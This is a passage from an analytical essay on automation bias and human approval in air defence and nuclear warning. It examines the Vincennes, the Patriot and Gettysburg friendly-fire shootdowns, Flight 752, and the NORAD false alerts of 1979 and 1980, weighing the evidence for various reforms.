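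Passing on information unasked would not have helped the Vincennes much, because the tactical information coordinator was already doing that, and his information was wrong. Summaries from the leader might have helped more. If Golf Whiskey had told everyone that he understood the aircraft to be descending, the radio operators reading out rising altitudes would have had a clear statement to contradict.

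TADMUS researchers also built a prototype display that plotted a track's altitude history and listed the evidence for and against its being a threat. It suited the Vincennes's problem well, since it would have shown contrary evidence to people who had already settled on an explanation. But better performance in a simulator is only indirect evidence about combat, because the volunteers knew they were being tested and nobody would die if they waited too long.

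### The Army's changes after 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army's first fix was to keep Patriot launchers on standby. It failed within ten days, when a battery shot down the F/A-18.

After that, according to Hawley, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised them to. Under this rule, the battery that shot down the Tornado would have had to ask someone else before firing. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thought the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

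No Patriot launched again during the invasion. The rule did no harm in 2003 only because, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who decide whether to engage. Instructors used incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification. Hawley thought the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right.

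The rest of Hawley's verdict was much less favourable. The Army had not made the training substantially longer, and most of the changes were additions to the old courses. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and showed the operators something new. Hawley gave no numbers, and he had some reason to be dissatisfied, since the Army had not adopted some of the new training approaches that specialists recommended. But his account of the tests is the closest thing to a published measurement of the Army's reforms, and it suggests that crews had learned about the particular mistakes of 2003 better than they had learned to doubt the system in general.

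American forces have also replaced Mode IV, which performed badly in Iraq, with a newer IFF mode called Mode 5. Mode 5 can help only when the equipment at both ends works.

### An argument from November 2024

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's summary, they concluded that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices about doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. They thought efforts to reduce the bias could succeed, although mishaps would still be possible.

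This fits the Patriot evidence well, since two inquiries had traced the crews' trust in the machine to the Army's training. The Navy was harder to judge. No Aegis ship seems to have shot down another friendly or civilian aircraft in the 36 years after Flight 655. But for most of that time Aegis crews rarely had to decide within minutes whether an aircraft was attacking them, so the lack of shootdowns didn't prove much about their training.

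The Navy's approach faced a much harder test starting in late 2023, when the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, began attacking ships in and around the Red Sea. More than 30 American surface warships fought there over the next two years. In December 2024, a month after the CSET study appeared, an Aegis cruiser shot down an American jet.

### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg is a Ticonderoga-class cruiser, like the Vincennes, and had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). It was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its group. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier group, oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy published a heavily redacted version of the report in December 2025.

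The Gettysburg's problems began well before it fired. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis then struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors with his concerns.

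The crew also had a poor picture of the sky. They had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead was having radar trouble too.

As the jets were returning to the carrier, a new watch took over in the combat information centre. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

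Two F/A-18s on their way to land appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. Hodges decided to fire. The first missile destroyed the jet just after its two crew members ejected. About a minute later, the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, which had recently refuelled from the destroyed jet. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

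The published accounts do not settle whether Aegis or a person first classified the jet as a missile, so it isn't clear whether the crew accepted a wrong machine classification, as the Patriot crews did. The known equipment faults mostly removed evidence that the jets were friendly, because IFF replies were sometimes out of date, did not appear in Mode 5, or were not matched to the right tracks.

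On a faulty console, a friendly jet whose replies did not appear could look the same as an object that had not replied. The Tornado's silence had misled the Patriot crew in a similar way, although that fault was probably in the aircraft. The operators on the Gettysburg needed to know whether their check was working before they could learn anything from a missing reply. The people on watch did not know about the fault, although others on the ship did.

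Investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Automation bias fits the Gettysburg better than it fits most of what happened on the Vincennes, because the Gettysburg's crew treated an empty space on the display as information.

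### Who the Navy blamed this time

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They wrote that his decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and was neither reasonable nor prudent.

In 1988 Crowe had judged Rogers by a much more lenient standard. He wrote that, given what was in Rogers's mind, "there was no other prudent or responsible course." Rogers also had correct information available on his ship, including the altitude on Golf Whiskey's readout. By the standard the Navy applied to Hodges, it would be much harder to call Rogers's decision prudent. The cases differ, however, because Hodges was firing at his own side's aircraft as they returned to a carrier he was there to protect, while Rogers was in the middle of a gunfight.

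It is unclear whether the Navy punished Hodges. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him of his post in January 2025. The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not specify whether he was removed for cause.

The investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), one cause was a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which is the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a senior officer is going wrong. Dotterway had found the same gap on the Vincennes, and TADMUS had spent years studying how teams under stress share what they know. Whatever the crew had learned was not enough, but the shootdown doesn't prove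 that the training was useless, because nobody has published how much of it reached this crew.

The staff around the captain were no quicker to intervene. At 11:25 p.m. universal time, the carrier group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that calls for a ceasefire went ignored or unheard.

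The delay probably made little difference to the second jet, because the two missiles launched within about a minute of each other, but it could easily have mattered to the third. As under Rogers's "command by negation", nobody overruled the mistake in time.

Since then the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, officials told reporters. They had found that the IFF problem affected the whole surface fleet, not only cruisers. It is worrying that the repair came only after a shootdown, when the ship's crew had seen the system fail repeatedly for weeks. The officials gave no measure of whether the fixes had worked, and one said he could not be fully confident that the Navy had addressed everything.

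### Iran and Kuwait

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the crew of a mobile missile unit had moved their vehicle without realigning it with north. The airliner therefore appeared more than 100 degrees away from its true direction and seemed to be approaching the capital. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the approval his orders required. A Canadian government team later accepted that a misidentification was likely, but complained that Iran had given too little evidence for its explanation.

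If Iran's account is right, the operator who shot down Flight 752 accepted a wrong picture from a machine that his own crew had set up badly. The case also shows a weakness in the Army's remedy of requiring a higher command's approval, which protects an aircraft only if the operator can reach that command or holds fire when he can't. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had only a radio relay to its headquarters.

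CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March, during the 2026 war with Iran, and that all six crew members survived. It says the cause was still under investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion, a claim they had an obvious motive to make. If a fighter pilot fired, the case has little bearing on crews who approve a shot from a console. Without an official finding, it can't count for or against any of the reforms.

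### Which faults the reforms reached

The table sets each main change against what is known about its results.

| Change | What it addressed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude on the large screens, and an IFF gate that follows the track (Navy, proposed 1988) | Display | No published test of the effect on identification; IFF failed in other ways on the Gettysburg |
| TADMUS team training (Navy, 1990s) | Crew | Better performance in simulators, but too little "forceful backup" on the Gettysburg |
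| Training on false tracks (Army, after 2003) | Crew | Similar incidents still occurred in tests, according to Hawley |
| Air Force approval for every Patriot shot (after April 2003) | Authority to fire | No more Patriot launches in the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles to show the cost |
| Aegis software fixes and 15 training initiatives (Navy, after 2024) | Equipment and crew | No published measure of the result |

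The display faults of 1988 were specific, and engineers could fix them one by one. But the Gettysburg's IFF broke down in ways that Fogarty's proposals did not cover, and two more general problems recurred. The crew did not know that the evidence on their screens was unreliable, and nobody with better information managed to stop the shot.

The Navy did not require its captains to ask permission before firing. A rule like the Army's might have saved the F/A-18, since people on the carrier were expecting the jets to land, and at least one of them saw friendly symbols at about the time the missiles launched. But a low-flying cruise missile can leave a ship very little time to respond, and the Houthis were firing cruise missiles that night. A captain who had to wait for an answer over circuits that were already failing might have lost his ship or the carrier.

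A narrower rule would limit the cruiser's defenses less. While aircraft are returning, the cruiser would need the carrier's confirmation before firing at an unknown track on the landing approach, but could fire at other tracks without it. A real missile might follow the same path as the jets, so commanders would have to decide beforehand how much of that risk to accept.

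## How much a few accidents can prove about human approval

The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns are famous because people died in them. When an officer looks at a threatening track, waits, and turns out to be right, nobody opens an inquiry. So human approval failed in nearly all the best-known cases, and we can't tell from them how often it works. To find out, someone would have to count the occasions on which a person could have approved a wrong shot.

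### Two engagements out of eleven

Hawley reported that 18% of Patriot's engagements in 2003 were fratricides, and this rate prompted General Vane to ask the Army Research Laboratory for help. The percentage is based on only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

One decision either way changes the rate a lot. If the battery that held fire on White's wingman had shot him down, the rate would have been 3 in 12, or 25%. If the battery that fired on the Tornado had waited, it would have been 1 in 10. The usual calculation for such a small sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%, and even that assumes the 11 engagements were alike and independent, which is generous.

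The rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had launched another 100 and Patriot had engaged them all, the rate would have fallen below 2%, even though the same two aircraft would have been lost and the crews would have been no more careful. The 18% rate was a good reason for the Army to be alarmed, but it isn't the chance that a crew will approve a mistaken shot.

Patriot's defenders compared the shootdowns with a much larger number of flights. An officer who had led a Patriot task force in Israel told Stars and Stripes that there had been more than 15,800 sorties over Iraq by mid-April, which he thought meant "99.8 percent success". Two shootdowns in 15,800 sorties is actually a success rate of 99.99%. Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, saw "a systemic problem". They could both be right, because a flaw that rarely shows up will still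 kill someone if enough aircraft are exposed to it.

| What counts as a chance to make the mistake | How many | The two shootdowns as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
| Sorties over Iraq by mid-April | 15,800 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Coalition sorties in the 30 days of the war | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units | Millions | About 1 in a million, or less |
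| False missile labels that a crew had to accept or reject | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the last row measures human approval, and nobody has published a figure for it.

### Shots that crews held back

The public record describes three friendly aircraft that Patriot's software labelled as missiles during the war. Crews fired at the Tornado and White's F/A-18 and held fire on White's wingman, so approval failed in two of these three cases. But Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 and crews fired on two, approval failed 1% of the time.

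Neither figure is much use for judging human approval. The dismissed false tracks may have been easy to rule out because they vanished in seconds or weren't heading toward anything important, while the one at Karbala looked very credible. It is also unclear how often a person dismissed them, because the software may have ranked some too low to engage.

The record for the Gulf in 1988 has the same gap. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that American warships challenged unidentified boats and aircraft every day, and that most of them answered and went on their way. While Flight 655 was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, the Vincennes challenged an Iranian P-3, a military patrol aircraft, 64 miles away. The pilot replied that he was on a search mission and would keep clear, and nobody fired at him. This case was easier than the airliner because the pilot answered, but the same crew was deciding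 about another Iranian aircraft in the same few minutes.

People can also make the opposite mistake of holding fire when they should shoot, as the captain of the Stark did. A tally of aircraft shot down by mistake leaves out this kind of error, so it makes whichever arrangement fires least look best.

### What a month of challenges taught the crews

Less's staff kept one useful count, of the 150 radio challenges that American ships issued in the month before the shootdown. Only two went to airliners, so the crew had reason to expect that a suspicious aircraft was military. But the ships chose whom to challenge, so the count leaves out airliners that flew past without attracting attention. It also gave the crew much less reason to expect an F-14, since only seven of the challenges went to F-14s, all after the middle of June.

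The US Department of Defense inquiry lists eight F-14 flights from Bandar Abbas in the eight days before the shootdown. The airline timetable for 3 July alone has seven departures, counting each multi-stop flight once. If that Sunday was typical, an aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas was several times more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The crew had the timetable, but there is no sign that anyone made this comparison, and it would have been a lot to ask during a gunfight.

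Even the two challenges to airliners included a mistake that might have killed people. On 8 June the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship told him to and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. If the two aircraft had collided, people would probably cite the Halyburton alongside the Vincennes.

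### Whether Patriot would have fired without people

Without human involvement, the Patriot battery would almost certainly still have shot down White's F/A-18. The battery was already on automatic, and only the human order to keep its launchers on standby had held it back, so it would have fired sooner.

The wingman's case counts in favour of human approval. The officers in the south did not fire at him, despite their orders, whereas a fully automatic battery with its launchers ready would presumably have fired. This account depends on Riggs's unnamed sources, so it is less certain than the account of White's death.

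The Tornado would probably also have been lost if the software had launched without human approval, since the crew added only an IFF query to the software's label. But nobody has published which mode the battery was in, and the Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol only as "largely automatic". It is also unclear how long the software would have waited before launching. If it had waited longer than the crew did, it might have reclassified the aircraft first.

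Across the whole war, people probably prevented some losses. If Patriot had fired at every track it labelled as a missile, the hundreds of false tracks would have led to far more than 11 engagements. Some of the restraint may have come from the software's ranking of threats, but the wingman's case suggests that some came from officers. Human approval therefore seems to have added almost nothing for the Tornado, but that is probably not true of the Patriot force as a whole.

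### Whether a rule based on Aegis data would have held fire

Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data, but did not say what the rule for firing would have been. The table applies three simple rules to Flight 655 and to the Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships in April 1988 without sending any IFF code.

| Rule | Flight 655 | The F-4s of April 1988 |
|---|---|---|
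| Fire at any unidentified aircraft that keeps closing and comes within 20 miles | Fires, ten miles earlier than Rogers did | Fires |
| Fire only at an aircraft that sends a military code | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Fire only at an aircraft that descends towards the ship | Holds fire | Depends on how they attack |

We can be quite sure what each rule would have done to Flight 655, because the tapes recorded its range, code and altitude. We are less sure which rule the Navy would have chosen. A year after the attack on the Stark, it is hard to imagine the Navy programming a ship to ignore a silent aircraft flying straight at it. The first rule seems the most likely of the three, and it would have destroyed the airliner even if nobody had misread anything.

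Aegis also had settings that determined how it treated certain tracks. Analysts examined the settings in force that morning, but the Pentagon removed them from the public version of the inquiry. They might show whether the ship would have fired by itself.

### The dispute over Captain Rogers

Another explanation is that the ship's captain, Rogers, mattered more than the system. Commander Carlson of the Sides had watched the Vincennes for a month before the shootdown and wrote that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit", according to the Los Angeles Times. In the U.S. Naval Institute's 1993 case study, David Evans, a Marine lieutenant colonel, wrote that Carlson saw the shootdown as the climax of an aggressiveness that Rogers had shown from his first weeks in the Gulf. In Newsweek's July 1992 investigation "Sea of Lies", John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Navy of hiding that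 the Vincennes was in Iranian waters, chasing gunboats it could have left alone.

The inquiry's own timeline partly supports the critics. One of the gunboats fired near the Vincennes's helicopter at 0615Z, and the ship headed north at high speed. It asked permission to open fire 24 minutes later, when the helicopter was no longer the issue. Less's command asked Rogers to check that the boats were not leaving. He answered that they were closing, got permission, and opened fire at 0643Z. But the Vincennes had been racing towards the boats, so the distance would have shrunk whatever the boats did.

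The ship's position is also fairly easy to check from the inquiry's findings, which put the wreckage 6.5 miles east of Hengham, an Iranian island, and the airliner eight miles almost due north of the Vincennes when the missiles hit. That places the ship roughly ten miles from the island, inside the 12-mile limit that Iran claims. At 0610Z, before the chase, it was about 13 miles from the island. The margins are small and the estimates are rough, but they support Newsweek's account of the ship's position. In its radio warnings, the crew told the airliner that it was approaching a warship "in international waters".

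The replies have some force too. Fogarty found that the boats fired first and that two of them turned towards the American ships. Crews on both the Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery reported small-arms fire from the boats. Crowe blamed Iran above all, for starting the fight and then letting an airliner fly into it, and in 1992 he denied that there had been a cover-up. When the Vincennes came home in October 1988, Rogers said he had had no other choice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*. Five weeks before the shootdown, he had not seemed eager for a fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Ship's Captain Discounted Threat on Arrival in Gulf* quotes him telling reporters, "It's a low-level threat," and reports that he did not consider the Iranians an enemy.

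A captain's remarks to reporters on arrival are weak evidence of how he will behave. Rogers also let the airliner come ten miles past the point where he had said he would fire, which doesn't fit a reckless man very well. Perhaps he was aggressive towards the boats and careful about the aircraft. If so, the critics are right about the fight with the boats, which helped create the noise, distraction and shortage of time, but they have not explained why the aircraft was labelled an F-14 or reported to be diving. A more cautious captain might never have been in that position, but if he had been, and had heard the same reports, he might well have fired too.

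### The wrong equipment in the wrong place

Other explanations concern where commanders sent these systems. The Vincennes's long-range radar was meant to give its crew more time, but Crowe admitted that operating near an airfield on land could severely reduce that advantage. He still defended sending an Aegis cruiser because he thought it was the best defence against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. Fogarty noted that the Navy's weapons had a longer range than the sensors it used to evaluate targets, and could often react faster.

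The Vincennes crew had trained hard for mines and fires but had prepared little for an unidentified aircraft flying inside an airway and away from its centre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach*.

The argument is stronger for Patriot, which by the Defense Science Board's count faced more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. Each extra Patriot unit added a radar that might misclassify a friendly aircraft as a missile. But commanders didn't know in advance how few missiles Iraq would fire.

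Technical failure, poor deployment, weak training and an aggressive captain can all contribute to the same shootdown. We can't separate their effects using only three shootdowns, because there are more candidate causes than cases. To learn how much a captain's temperament matters, for example, someone would need to compare many captains facing similar radar tracks, and any Navy records of such encounters are not public.

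### Reasonable decisions and meaningless control

Most of the official inquiries defended the people who fired. Fogarty concluded that Rogers "acted in a prudent manner" on the information he had, and Crist and Crowe agreed. The British board found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. If these findings are correct, and critics often treat them as a whitewash, they are stronger evidence against human approval as a safeguard than a finding of blame would be. The Navy could hope that a better captain would have held fire if Rogers was careless, but if he was reasonable, another reasonable captain would also have fired, and requiring a captain's approval did not make the shootdown less likely.

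Bode and Watts start from that problem, though they write about weapons in general. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four sets of failures: the Vincennes, the Patriot fratricides, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Flight 752 over Tehran. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators can't deliberate because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding, and each new automatic feature takes over another task, which leaves operators with less control.

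They argue that this has happened without anyone deciding that it should. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, and the practice has created an unspoken norm about what role for a person is acceptable. They worry that this norm will undercut the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where governments have been discussing human control since 2014. They want international law to require their conditions for real control, such as the ability to question the machine's choice. They think that good training is necessary but not enough, and that operators are at present "unintentionally, set up to fail".

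How much their four cases prove depends on the claim. They claim that human control has become meaningless in some situations, and one good case is enough to show that. The Tornado is a very good one. The Vincennes fits their first sense, because Rogers had little time and too much to attend to, but not their second, because Aegis had not taken over identification from the crew.

Four accidents, all chosen because they were failures, can't show that human control in general has been shrinking. The catalogue shows that the automatic features exist, but not how crews use them. After 2003 the American forces moved towards more human control, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its authorisation. Bode and Watts acknowledge some tactical changes but see no deeper rethink, which seems fair. They also ask governments to open their operating practices to scrutiny. Armed forces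 would do more to settle the argument by publishing how often crews rejected a machine's classification, and how often they were right, than another study of the Vincennes would.

### Whether better automation is the remedy

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that the machine should be improved. According to Hawley, Patriot's developers kept looking for technical answers, such as more artificial intelligence and ways to recognise aircraft that don't answer IFF (identification friend or foe) signals.

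Critics tend to underestimate this position. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado, and they would have worked on every battery at once. A crew with ten seconds or even a minute to decide will never be a very good check. On the Vincennes, a program that compared spoken reports with the recorded altitude would have caught the false reports that the airliner was descending, though nobody had such a program in 1988.

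Engineers can fix only the errors they know about. Hawley calls automation "brittle", meaning that it copes badly with situations its designers did not expect, such as the sky full of friendly aircraft in 2003. He also found that more capable software can make operators' remaining work harder. When the Army tested a major Patriot upgrade in 2006, its evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Yet the request to release the software contained, in Hawley's words, the usual "all is well with the system" comments.

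The Defense Science Board asked the Pentagon both to repair IFF and improve the links between systems, and to give operators more control over each engagement. The Army tried something similar in the same 2006 test, by moving the firing decision from the two people in the van to a larger team at battalion headquarters. Hawley thought this might give the team a better picture of the sky, if they could produce it in time. He compared the new centre to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, the same kind of room where the Vincennes's crew convinced one another that an airliner was an F-14.

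## Where people judge machine warnings in the nuclear chain

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives a count of how often people in nuclear warning examined a possible threat on their screens and decided it was harmless. The count covers the 18 months to June 1980, and air defence has no published equivalent. The report, by two US senators, concerns false alarms that had sent American bomber crews to their aircraft. It is also an unusually detailed public account of how a warning travels. The armed forces have since replaced much of the equipment, so the procedure described here dates from around 1980 unless a later date is given.

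### From satellite to president

The United States watches for missiles with two kinds of sensor, an approach the military calls "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the infrared light from a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. Something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor, such as a hot patch on the earth's surface, is unlikely to cause one in the other.

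Four command posts assessed the results:

- NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America.
- Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers.
- The National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.
- An alternate centre in Maryland.

NORAD's computers analysed the data from every sensor and sent the results to the other three posts. The satellites and the newest coastal radars, called Pave Paws, also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare this direct data with NORAD's results.

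When the data were ambiguous, the posts held a conference call. The first kind, a missile display conference, involved duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. The third kind, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

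A land-based missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. For missiles launched from submarines off the American coast, an older radar network gave three to seven minutes. Hart and Goldwater warned that the first of these submarine missiles could destroy many of the sensors and command posts.

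| Step | Land-based missile | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 25 to 30 minutes before impact | Shortly after launch |
| Radar confirms it | About 15 minutes before impact | Within minutes of launch; 3 to 7 minutes before impact on the older radars |
| NORAD judges whether it is real | No published limit; 8 minutes in November 1979 | No published limit |
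| White House joins the call | 1 minute after the call began, in March 1980 | No separate figure |
| President decides | 3 to 7 minutes | Whatever time is left |

The figure of three to seven minutes for the president comes from Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. He was retelling what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him.

These times come from different events, so adding them gives only a rough idea. But if NORAD needed eight minutes and the president seven, a land-based attack would leave 10 to 15 minutes to send and carry out an order, provided that everyone started when the satellites detected the launch. If they waited for the radars, no time would be left. Confirmation by a second sensor is the best protection against a false alarm, but waiting for it uses up about half of the warning. If a submarine fired from close to the coast,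 eight minutes would probably be too long even without that wait.

### Where a person can accept, reject or reword the warning

People could change what happened to a machine's warning at five points before anyone considered a launch.

1. Duty officers at the command posts read the displays and decided whether to call a conference.
2. SAC's duty controller decided whether to send bomber crews to their aircraft. Until June 1980 his instructions were to do so on any indication of an attack, which left him little to judge.
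3. NORAD's commander decided whether the data showed a threat. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office, notes that NORAD sent out "confidence assessments" along with its warnings. A number on a screen became one officer's statement of how sure he was.
4. The senior officers in a threat assessment conference weighed that statement. A White House aide listened and decided what to pass on.
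5. The national security adviser decided whether to call the president, who would hear a spoken summary.

Gates's story shows how much could change at the last two points. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

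It is unclear which alarm this was. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour of the calls fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, fits the November alarm. Gates heard the story second-hand and may have merged the two alarms.

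### What the conference counts measure

In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69. That is 3,850 conferences in 18 months, or about seven a day. The routine ones dealt with things like heat sources that plainly weren't an attack and changes to the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in that time. GAO listed a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but four seems to be right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that officers contained the alarm below that level.

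Two of the four warnings began with a real object. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the incident had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in an exercise. The computer's range of possible impact points for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. He thought the officers had been prudent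 to convene it. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the call began, so part of the military response started before the senior people joined.

These figures show that people rejected false warnings very reliably, but not whether they would have recognised a real attack in time. No attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record.

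Constant false warnings may also make people careless. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### November 1979: a convincing attack

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning computers. The National Security Archive later put the number of missiles shown at 1,400. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning appeared at all four command posts and looked like an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles.

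The military reacted before anyone had established that the warning was false. Bomber crews went to their planes, missile crews went on higher alert, and at least ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not on board.

The officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes, and that eight minutes after the data first appeared, NORAD was confident there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes to find that the satellite data did not confirm the attack. Both could be right if the commander took two more minutes to give his formal assessment.

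Only the sensors' own data could have quickly exposed this alarm as false. The attack looked realistic by design. The agreement between the four command posts did not confirm it, because all four were displaying the output of the same computers, much as the Patriot batteries at Karbala had shared the same flaw.

Early reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, test software had somehow crossed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system. GAO thought this should prevent the same error, which seems reasonable even without knowing exactly how it happened.

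### June 1980: a chip that wrote the number two

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Soon afterwards SAC's screens showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones.

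Hart and Goldwater say that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were not all seeing the same data. The last two were a matter of luck. If the chip had sent the same plausible numbers to everyone, only the sensor data would have exposed the error, as it did in November.

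The response continued after the officers had decided there was no threat. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everybody knew this. But such a conference automatically started protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning came back. SAC again sent its crews out to start their engines. It is surprising that the same fault could cause this response twice in one week, when everyone involved had just seen it and NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

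Before the June alarms, NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending to the other posts. Afterward it added a display for this, changed the format of the test messages, and required its commander to release every outgoing warning. SAC changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers. Of these changes, SAC's did the most to make a person judge a warning instead of carrying out a rule.

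Officials described the danger of June 1980 differently. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the country been close to nuclear war, since people had correctly judged the false data and many more steps stood between starting an engine and launching an attack. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible, because the senators were asking whether anyone had nearly launched nuclear weapons, while GAO was also worried about what the alerts themselves might set off.

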